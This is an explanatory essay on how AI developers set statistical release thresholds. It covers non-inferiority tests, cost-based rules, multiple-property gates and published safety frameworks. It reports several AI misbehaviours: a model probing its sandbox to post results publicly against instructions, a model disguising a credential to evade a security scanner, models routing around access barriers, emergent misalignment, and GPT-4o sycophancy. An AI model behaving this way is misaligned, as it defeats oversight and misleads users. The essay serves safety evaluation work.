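A correlation describes a group of models, but a release decision usually concerns only one. If coherence and robustness follow the usual bell-curve pattern, a rank correlation of 0.43 implies these probabilities:

| | If coherence were useless | With a correlation of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| The more coherent of two targets gives the more robust model | 50% | 65% |
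| A target in the top quarter for coherence gives a model in the top quarter for robustness | 25% | 45% |
| A target in the top quarter for coherence gives a model in the bottom quarter for robustness | 25% | 9% |

Knowing a target's coherence narrows the plausible range for the model's robustness by only about 10%. The correlation between the two is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

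The likelihood ratio also shows how weak this evidence is. Learning that a target is in the top half for coherence lowers the odds that the model is in the bottom half for robustness by a factor of about 1.8. Running about 120 independent prompts without a failure would lower the odds that a model fails 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, by the same factor. Most developers could run those prompts in minutes.

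A correlation also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough to release. It would be the same whether all 64 were above a release threshold or all were below it. Coherence is therefore more useful for choosing between lists of values before paying to train on them than for deciding whether to release a model. A developer who picks the more coherent list each time will do better on average, but should still test the finished model under pressure.

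### Training a model to keep its good behaviour

Developers can also try to make a property last. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported that training a model on beneficial traits reduced the damage from later harmful training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, did the same to a baseline model, and measured how far the scores of each fell:

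| Evaluation | Baseline's loss | Loss after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment Questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec Compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training made both models much worse at giving medical advice, as intended, but it damaged the baseline's other behaviour much more. On the last three evaluations, scores fell by an average of 0.36 for the baseline and 0.10 for the other model.

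The comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the baseline had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They also tested only one kind of harmful fine-tuning and call the evidence preliminary.

A fairer comparison for pressure from prompts used a baseline that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the score of the model with beneficial training only from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be careful and helpful raised both scores by about 0.09. The beneficial training therefore made the model harder to push towards harm without making it less responsive to good instructions, at least on these evaluations.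 It also slightly increased refusals, from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday conversations.

The study compares two models after harmful fine-tuning, so it supports a training method but does not provide a way to predict robustness. A developer with a third model would still have to run the harmful fine-tuning to learn how much of the property that model would lose.

### When a model should give way

Resistance to change isn't always good. A company that builds a product on a model may have legitimate reasons to change how the model behaves. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied this at eBay by having two models decide whether to remove or allow medical claims and possible hate speech. They first recorded each model's decisions without any policy. They then gave it a more permissive or a stricter policy and counted how often it changed the decisions that, by their definition,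 conflicted with the new policy:

| Model and content | Changed under the permissive policy | Changed under the stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical claims | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B, medical claims | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hate speech | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B, hate speech | 73.4% | 58.1% |

Fine-tuning the models on examples of the new policy often seemed to make them more resistant. For Mistral, the share of changed decisions fell in all four cases. For Llama under the stricter hate-speech policy, it fell from 48.0% to 21.3%.

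These figures probably overstate the resistance. If a model had first allowed an item, Barreto and colleagues counted it as a conflict with the stricter policy, although that policy still permits some items, such as medical claims with mainstream support. For Llama after fine-tuning, the published percentages imply that 99 of the 127 supposed conflicts were posts labelled neither hateful nor offensive, which the policy gave no reason to remove. The model changed its decision on 22 of the other 28, so much of its apparent resistance may have been correct behaviour.

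The same problem affects the study's explanation of the resistance. Barreto and colleagues measured how strongly the fine-tuning examples influenced each decision, and used this to separate changed decisions from unchanged ones. The measure scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, in six of the eight cases in their table, although they report seven in the text. But the measure may partly have separated posts that broke the policy from posts that didn't.

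A model that ignored every later instruction would get a perfect score for resisting harmful ones. A developer who measures persistence should therefore list, before testing, the changes the model should resist and the changes it should accept, and report a separate failure rate for each list.

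## Turning a measure into a release rule

When GPT-6 Astra hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a way around it in 19% of OpenAI's test runs at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would pass a rule that requires each model to be no worse than its predecessor, but fail one that caps the rate at 5%. A developer has to choose its rule before seeing the figures, because otherwise it can pick whichever rule gives the result it wants.

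### A fixed cap or a comparison with the last model

A cap on the failure rate works best when the rate corresponds to something in actual use, such as how many false reports users will receive. The rate in OpenAI's barrier test doesn't, because every run starts just after the model has hit a barrier, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary work. For that test, comparing two models on the same runs is more informative than a cap.

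A new model can pass a comparison with the last one even if both are unacceptable. If Sol's 64% was too high, for example, Astra could have scored 60% and still passed. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) also point out in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that small losses allowed at each release can add up to a large one. If each release may lose two percentage points on a property, ten releases can lose 20. They suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or setting a single limit on total losses across the series.

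*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. The paper's release rule blocks a new version if its accuracy falls by more than five points on the held-out tests of any earlier release. A check like this prevents drift only if it measures each fall from the original score rather than the latest one.

A developer can use both kinds of rule for the same property, with a cap to limit the harm to users and a comparison to catch declines that stay below the cap.

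### An estimate or an upper limit

Suppose the cap is 1% and the test has 500 prompts. If the rule uses the observed failure rate, a model passes with up to five failures, so a model that truly fails 1.2% of the time would pass about 44% of the time. If the rule instead requires the 95% upper limit to be below 1%, a model can have at most one failure, and the same model would pass less than 2% of the time.

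The stricter rule also rejects more good models. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass 29% of the time, compared with 96% under the rule that uses the observed rate. Only a larger test can reduce both the chance of rejecting a good model and the chance of passing a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules for comparing models. Let D̂ be the new model's observed score minus the old one's, σ the standard error of that difference, and ε the loss the developer will tolerate. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645.

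- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- No detected harm: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε.
- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

The no-detected-harm rule blocks a model only if the test gives strong evidence that it is worse by more than the tolerance, so a small or noisy test makes passing easier. The non-inferiority rule passes a model only if the test gives strong evidence that it is not worse by more than the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the new model is actually worse by 0.20, and the standard error is 0.10. The model would pass 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule, 7% under a rule that only compares the point estimate with the tolerance, and 0.08% under the non-inferiority rule.

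People often use the no-detected-harm argument informally. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra did worse than Sol on hateful requests that include images, but that the decline is not statistically significant. A reader also needs to know how large a decline the test could have missed.

Testing more groups of cases can make the problem worse. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues made the new model slightly worse than the tolerance allowed on one group and better than the old model on all the others. With 32 groups of 512 cases each, the no-detected-harm rule released the new model in 99.7% of trials, up from 92.7% when it tested only the group with the decline. The rule adjusts for 32 chances of a false alarm, which makes a real decline harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule released the model in 2.6% of trials.

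A release rule based on the point estimate is also a poor safeguard. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated this rule with a tolerance of three percentage points and 20 to 200 test cases, and the rule released 29% to 42% of the models that had become worse. The paper's own Bayesian rule released 22% to 35% of them, which is still high.

Showing non-inferiority takes a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious version of the rule on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of three percentage points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. The rule rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy. No update could have passed, because by their formula the new network had to beat the old one by about 38 percentage points on every digit, and the old one already read about 95% of the images correctly. An update that scored the same as the old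 network would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass. A developer should therefore check before testing that a perfect model could pass.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the candidate model is unacceptable. Releasing it then costs P × C_bad on average, where C_bad is the cost of releasing an unacceptable model. Holding it costs (1 − P) × C_hold, where C_hold is the cost of holding an acceptable one. Releasing is cheaper when

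P / (1 − P) < C_hold / C_bad

The left side is the odds that the model is unacceptable. A test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so that ratio has to fall to

τ = (C_hold / C_bad) / prior odds

Suppose a developer puts the prior odds that its model is unacceptable at 1:4, and thinks a bad release would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay. The odds have to fall from 0.25 to 0.02 before release, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.08 or lower. If an unacceptable model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, no failures in 502 prompts is enough. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the developer needs 5,048 prompts without a failure.

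It is hard to estimate how much worse a bad release would be than a delay, but the size of the test isn't very sensitive to this ratio. If a bad release would be 500 times as bad as a delay rather than 50 times, the developer needs about 457 more prompts at the 1% rate. Making both failure rates ten times lower multiplies the number of prompts by ten. People who disagree about the ratio may therefore still agree on a test, provided they agree on which failure rate is unacceptable.

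The test can continue after a few failures. In the 1% example, each failure roughly doubles the likelihood ratio, and about 139 more prompts without a failure bring it back down. A test with 2,000 prompts could therefore allow ten failures.

The 502 prompts are a bare minimum. When the likelihood ratio is exactly 0.08, releasing the model has the same average loss as holding it, so a test of this size hardly improves on holding every model. The table shows this for a developer whose models are unacceptable one time in five, with a loss of 1 for a needless delay and 50 for a bad release. It leaves out the cost of testing.

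| Rule | Model failing 1% of the time passes | Model failing 0.5% of the time passes | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Hold every model | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| No failures in 502 prompts | 0.6% | 8% | 0.80 |
| At most 10 failures in 2,000 | 1.1% | 58% | 0.44 |
| At most 32 failures in 5,000 | 0.4% | 93% | 0.10 |

This calculation assumes that every model has one of the two failure rates. It also gives all losses equal weight, whoever bears them. But the developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while users and the public bear much of the harm from a bad release. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too lenient a threshold.

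### Combining several properties

If a release rule requires no failures on 299 prompts, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 5% chance of passing. But the rule also blocks about a quarter of the models that fail on just 0.1% of prompts.

If the rule covers 20 properties and tests each with its own 299 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time on every property will pass all 20 tests only about 0.25% of the time. In other words, the rule would block 399 out of 400 good models. A test with about three times as many prompts and a few allowed failures mostly solves this:

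| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 299 | Chance of at most 4 failures in 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% on each of 20 properties | 0.25% for all 20 | 95% for all 20 |

Requiring a model to pass on every property doesn't weaken the protection against bad models. A model that fails 1% of the time on even one property has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many properties the rule covers. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general, so the developer doesn't need a stricter test for each property when there are many.

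A weighted total rejects fewer models but, like any overall score, can hide a dangerous weakness. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses both approaches for software that controls robot arms. The software must meet five separate limits, and it also gets a score from 0 to 100 in which collisions count for 25%. Software with the worst possible collision result could still score 75 if it did everything else perfectly. Only the five limits decide whether the software passes. A total is more useful afterwards, for choosing among candidates that meet every limit.

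*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies a compromise in which a model must pass at least r of k tests. This rule suits several imperfect tests of the same property, but Pollanen warns against using it to waive requirements that are each mandatory. In his example, every test misses 30% of unacceptable models and wrongly fails 5% of acceptable ones. There are 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, as there might be among the versions saved during training, and the developer wants 99% of released models to be acceptable.

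If the tests' errors are independent, requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets this target and keeps nearly every acceptable model. Requiring all 20 would keep only 36% of them. But similar tests tend to miss the same flaws. When Pollanen sets the correlation between the tests' underlying scores at 0.3, even among models that pass all 20 tests, only 86% are acceptable. Reaching 99% then takes 74 tests with no failures, and the rule rejects 70% of the acceptable models. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes 5,182 tests and rejects over 90% of them.

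These figures come from a mathematical model, not real releases, but they show that guessing the correlation is risky. In another example, a developer tests 500 candidates, ten of them acceptable, and requires each to pass all 12 tests. The developer can expect to release 0.4 unacceptable models if the correlation is 0.2, but 4.3 if it is really 0.4. To measure the correlation, the developer needs models it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable, and has to analyze each group separately. Otherwise, the difference in quality between the groups will make the tests seem more correlated than they are.

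### What happens after a failure

A developer will usually change a blocked model and try again. Every attempt gives an unacceptable model another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% each time, 14 independent attempts give it a 51% chance of passing at least once. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer that tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed. The developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates cut this to 3%.

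Their procedure therefore ends the attempt after a failure and keeps the old model in service. A repaired model counts as a new candidate and needs new test data, unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start. The developer can also divide the error allowance among attempts, for example by allowing a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a model on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later one. The total risk then stays below 5% however many attempts the developer makes.

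If the model hasn't changed, the developer can continue the same test with new prompts under a stopping rule fixed in advance. In the cost example, testing could continue until the likelihood ratio falls to 0.08. A model that fails 1% of the time would have at most an 8% chance of reaching that ratio, however long testing continued. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would reach it after about 1,600 prompts on average.

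The rule also has to cover missing results. *The Frontier Must Grow* treats any check that nobody ran as failed, so a developer can't pass a model by leaving out an inconvenient test. Its software can also restore the version the current one was trained from if a problem appears after release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded when a model failed in use. Staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another, it split up a login credential and disguised the pieces to get past a security scanner.

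OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity and restored limited access. Because the replay used past incidents, it is better evidence about known failures than about new ones.

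### Who publishes a number, and who chooses it

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of changes under which the system must stay reliable. A statistical tool would then feed the system randomly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

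Their example is an automatic emergency brake for cars, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which they take from aviation. They have not certified a real system, and their method could not realistically verify a limit this low. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. Getting the margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ test images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images a second.

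The tool also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, but they often don't for language models given text with typing errors. It covers only random changes, not deliberate attacks. The proposal's more useful idea is that the people who measure the failure rate shouldn't also decide how much failure is acceptable.

Kim publishes all five limits for robot arms and says that they derive from industrial safety standards. Under the three absolute limits, the robot must grasp the object in at least 92% of attempts, drop it in at most 3% and never collide with anything else. Under the two relative limits, it may take at most 10% longer than a baseline and miss its grasp at most 20% more often. Kim tested seven AI models on 68 simulated industrial tasks, and none completed any of them. Any reasonable threshold would have blocked all seven models, so the experiment doesn't show whether Kim's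 limits are well chosen.

Because the limits apply to observed results, a robot could pass by completing 68 tasks without a collision, yet its true collision rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 4.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The ban on collisions also becomes stricter as the test gets longer. A robot that collides on average once in 100 tasks would pass a 68-task test about half the time, but would almost never pass a 1,000-task test.

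Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each developer defines its own criteria for accepting a risk, adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't prescribe a failure rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

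An upper confidence limit allows for chance in the test, while a safety margin allows for everything else, such as users whose prompts differ from the test prompts. A developer can base the margin on the accuracy of its own past forecasts. For example, doubling OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have covered the real rate for 15 of the 20 behaviours.

OpenAI's rule for Astra applied before the model's release. After agents in a hacking test broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block staff from using Astra as a coding agent. It introduced them this early because a model with Astra's hacking skills could do serious damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and was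 holding its largest planned training run until it had more of that evidence. It restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI chose its own standard and does not state it in these announcements. *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions strengthened "thresholds" for alignment but gives no values, and the system card's account of internal deployment doesn't say which result would have blocked the model. The card does report many test results. In one test, Astra never tried to get around a second model that had rejected its action, while Sol did in 5% of runs. Outsiders can see from these results that Astra improved, but they can't check whether it met OpenAI's standard or how close it came to failing.

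### Should a number decide?

OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is a good argument for relying on overall judgement. The company's existing evaluations had not captured the kind of behaviour the model showed in the sandbox, so a rule based only on those evaluations could not have stopped it. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Numbers can also give false confidence about properties they barely measure. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, dismisses broad claims about alignment that rest on counts of flags from everyday tasks. Some decisions also involve trade-offs that are hard to write down in advance. Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it respected restrictions more often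 than Sol did. A rule against any property getting worse would have blocked the release.

One objection to relying on judgement is that outsiders can't check it. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, although xAI, for example, publishes numerical limits for some behaviours. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", without making clear who has the final say. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A Californian law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a developer that has only promised to consider a step is unlikely to violate its framework by not taking it.

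Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' written frameworks, so a company with a vague framework may still make careful decisions. But the people making those decisions also face the consequences of a delay, and without a stated threshold, nobody else can tell whether those consequences changed the outcome.

The arguments for judgement mostly support using it to block a model that has met every threshold, and give much less reason to use it to release a model that has missed one. In the case of the long-running model, judgement led OpenAI to pause access, and a fixed threshold would not have prevented the pause. A release rule can therefore treat its thresholds as necessary but not sufficient. When a threshold turns out to be wrong, perhaps because the grader was faulty or the rule didn't foresee a reasonable trade-off, the developer can publish, before release, the failed result,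 the reason for the exception and the name of the person who approved it.

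## Setting thresholds when few properties have been measured

Suppose a developer has good thresholds for five properties, including refusing requests for weapons and reporting honestly on finished work, and the candidate model meets all five. Users will also depend on untested properties, such as whether the model keeps secrets, admits doubt or leaves alone the files it wasn't asked to touch. The developer has to judge all of these properties when deciding on release, but the five passes by themselves only support a claim about the properties tested. Whether they are also evidence about the rest depends on how the developer chose the five, and on whether good behaviour carries over from one property to another.

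### If the developer had chosen at random

In the best case, the developer has a list of every property that matters, picks at random which ones to measure, and uses tests that never make mistakes. The calculation is then the same as for a clean result, with properties in place of prompts. If the model passes on all k measured properties, the 95% upper limit on the share of the others that it fails is

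1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Properties measured, all passing | Share of the rest that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The formula assumes a very long list of properties, but a shorter list changes the result little. If 100 properties matter and the model passes on 20 of them, up to 12 of the other 80 (15%) could still fail. Even one failure may be too many, and if the model fails on only one of the 100, a random sample of 20 will miss it 80% of the time.

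No developer has such a list or picks properties at random. Developers tend to measure properties that are easy to score, have a public benchmark or caused trouble in the previous release. Sometimes a benchmark doesn't measure what they think it does. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, whose accuracy score is often the only result on social bias in recent commercial releases. The models' ranking on that score was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

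Developers also train their models on many of the properties they test, which makes the models more likely to pass on those properties than on the rest. Suppose a developer is five times as likely to measure a property that the model keeps as one that it breaks. Passing on 20 out of 20 would then be consistent with up to about 45% of all properties failing, the same as passing on five properties chosen at random. The bias can also run the other way, because a developer that tests whatever worries it most may already have covered the worst failures. Nobody can correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

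### Does good behaviour carry over?

Passing a few tests would be much stronger evidence about unmeasured properties if properties tended to hold or fail together. The most striking evidence that they sometimes do is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

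Nadaf looked for the cause in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The difference in activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern during harmful fine-tuning cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised that share to as much as 45.4%. The model therefore seems to have something like a shared setting for what kind of speaker it is, which would explain why bad behaviour spreads.

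*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lists seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, in which the effect did not appear. In Nadaf's runs, misaligned answers were no more common after training on insecure code than after training on the security-course version. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the two can be separated.

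Emergent misalignment makes a serious failure on one property a reason to suspect the others, but a pass on one property is weak evidence that the others are fine. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance, so the choice of questions can matter a lot. At either rate, a broadly misaligned model would answer most questions acceptably. At a rate of 6%, a test with 50 varied questions would catch such a model about 95% of the time. A clean result would then be evidence against broad misalignment as a shared cause of failure, but it would not rule out failures with separate causes.

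Good behaviour may spread too, as the beneficial-trait training by Jagadeesh and colleagues suggested, but it doesn't spread reliably. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether a model less eager to please also refuses more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on flattering answers. During some runs they switched on an internal feature linked to flattery, to reduce the pressure on the model to learn flattery, and switched the feature off after training.

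In the largest model, this lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised the refusal rate on 296 clearly harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and the refusal rate also fell, by 7.1 points. Making the models more sycophantic didn't consistently lower the refusal rate.

The results changed when Wang and colleagues added a line of praise, trust or disappointment that urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on flattery had lowered refusals of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. Selected versions trained with the feature switched on recovered more than half of the loss in the middle-sized model and about 95% in the largest. Some of these versions used revised training recipes that the researchers call exploratory, so the exact figures may not replicate. The pattern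 still makes sense, because sycophancy is closely related to giving in to a pushy user and only loosely related to answering a plain harmful request.

### How much one score reveals about another

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 image classifiers that recognised animal species, detected cancer in medical images or identified land use from satellite pictures. The researchers scored each classifier on five properties: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on somewhat different data, resistance to deliberate manipulation, how well its confidence matched its success, and whether it could flag inputs unlike anything it had seen. For most pairs of scores, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. The researchers concluded that any metric a developer doesn't measure could have a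 wide range of values.

The technical paper reports that the best models trained with data augmentation improved on nearly every metric, most of all on how well their confidence matched their success. Data augmentation means adding slightly edited copies of the training images. Combining several models also improved most scores, as did starting from a model already trained on other images. These results conflict with the summary from CSET, the Georgetown centre, which states that almost every change to training improved only one metric at a time and gives data augmentation as its example. The weak correlations apply to models built in similar ways, because the researchers first subtracted the average for each type of training. A better method can therefore raise several scores together, even though one of a model's scores is a poor guide to its others.

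These were image classifiers from 2023, so the result may not apply to language models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, provide more direct evidence from eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They found that a single "safety" trait explained 47% of the variation between models, while three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks. If scores follow the usual bell curve, these correlations show how far one result narrows the likely range of another:

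| Known result | Unknown result | Correlation | Range narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 54% |
| Refusals on either of these | Willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful | −0.67 to −0.77 | 26% to 36% |
| Strictness of refusals | Handling of harm that depends on context | 0.65 | 24% |
| One agent-safety benchmark | Another agent-safety benchmark | 0.22 | 2% |
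| Strictness of refusals | Truthfulness | 0.01 | 0% |

How often a model refuses one kind of harmful request helps predict how often it refuses other kinds. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also found that one trait largely explained whether models refused requests on very different harmful topics. Refusal rates essentially do not predict truthfulness. A model that easily meets a threshold for refusing harmful requests is also more likely than others to refuse harmless ones, which is a particular problem for a release rule.

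Even benchmarks with the same label can rank models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 models on every combination of five benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. The scoring methods caused more variation than the prompts, which also casts some doubt on the third trait that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified, because that trait rests on the only two of their eight benchmarks that a program scored by matching fixed phrases.

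All these correlations come from collections of very different models. One score probably predicts another even less well when a developer compares its last two models, which are much more alike.

### Two numbers at xAI

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) shows what happens when a few thresholds have to support a whole release. In August 2025, the company, which develops the Grok models, set two numerical criteria for deployment. To limit malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI planned to add more thresholds. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the same two.

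Even if xAI had picked these properties at random and the model had passed on both, up to 78% of the others could still fail. Critics also object that a 50% limit on dishonesty is far too high. They add that MASK tests whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which is little evidence of whether it would pursue hidden goals of its own. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and is asked whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A capable model could easily recognise this as a test.

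The limit on restricted queries is ambiguous. One model might always answer the same 5% of queries, while another might answer every query on 5% of attempts. Both would have the same answer rate, but a user could eventually get the second model to answer any restricted query by retrying. xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks.

xAI was open about some of the difficulties. It wrote that realistic tests are hard to build, that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises one, and that nobody can foresee everything the public will do with a model. Two thresholds may have been all it felt able to state.

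About a week after publishing the August framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1. The model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, well above the limit. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding, but the framework had no exemption for coding models. Still, publishing the limit let anyone see that the model had missed it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, no longer contains any numerical criterion or mentions MASK. xAI now applies unspecified acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and makes the final decision by overall judgement. The new text covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and xAI may have internal limits that it doesn't publish. Dropping a poor threshold can be an improvement, but without a public replacement, outsiders couldn't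 tell if another model missed xAI's limits as Grok Code Fast 1 did.

### GPT-4o and the missing sycophancy test

A developer can fail to measure a property it already cares about. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

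OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to launch a model update. Tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were already studying related problems.

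The user trial was misleading here because people often like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely as a sound one to get good ratings. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse. More measures of user satisfaction would have increased confidence in the model without providing more evidence that it was sound. A simple comparison of the company's rules for model behaviour with its list of release tests would have exposed the gap before launch.

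OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when its only evidence is rough measurements or testers' impressions. This is a sensible rule for properties that have no threshold yet. It causes some false alarms, since testers will sometimes dislike a model that is fine.

### Narrower claims and provisional thresholds

A developer that has measured only a few properties can claim less by publishing which properties it has and hasn't measured, and restricting the release to uses where the unmeasured ones matter little. For example, if a file-review agent can read files but not change them, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would delete one without asking. Such restrictions make the product less useful, and they have to be enforced technically, because a warning in the documentation won't stop a customer from giving the agent more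 access.

The developer can also set a *provisional threshold*, which is stricter than it would otherwise choose and expires on a fixed date or after a stated event. A developer that would normally accept a 5% rate of false work reports might accept only 2.5% until it has tested ten more properties. Without an expiry condition, a temporary threshold easily becomes permanent. xAI kept its two thresholds from August to December without making the promised additions.

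A margin on one property protects another only if the two are related. Suppose the failure rates for both vary equally widely across models on a logarithmic scale, with correlation r. Requiring a rate ten times lower on the measured property then lowers the typical rate on the unmeasured one by a factor of 10^r. At a correlation of 0.89, that is a factor of 7.8, but at 0.22 it is only 1.7, and at 0.01 the margin has practically no effect. The stricter limit also takes about ten times as many prompts to verify. Kaur's cost-based thresholds can't cover an untested property either, because there is no measured failure rate to compare with the threshold.

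### Borrowing data from other properties

Often a developer has some data on a property but not enough. It could analyse that property alone and get a very wide interval, or merge the results for all properties into one rate and lose the differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each property's estimate towards the average for all of them, and moves it further when there is less data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the basic formula:

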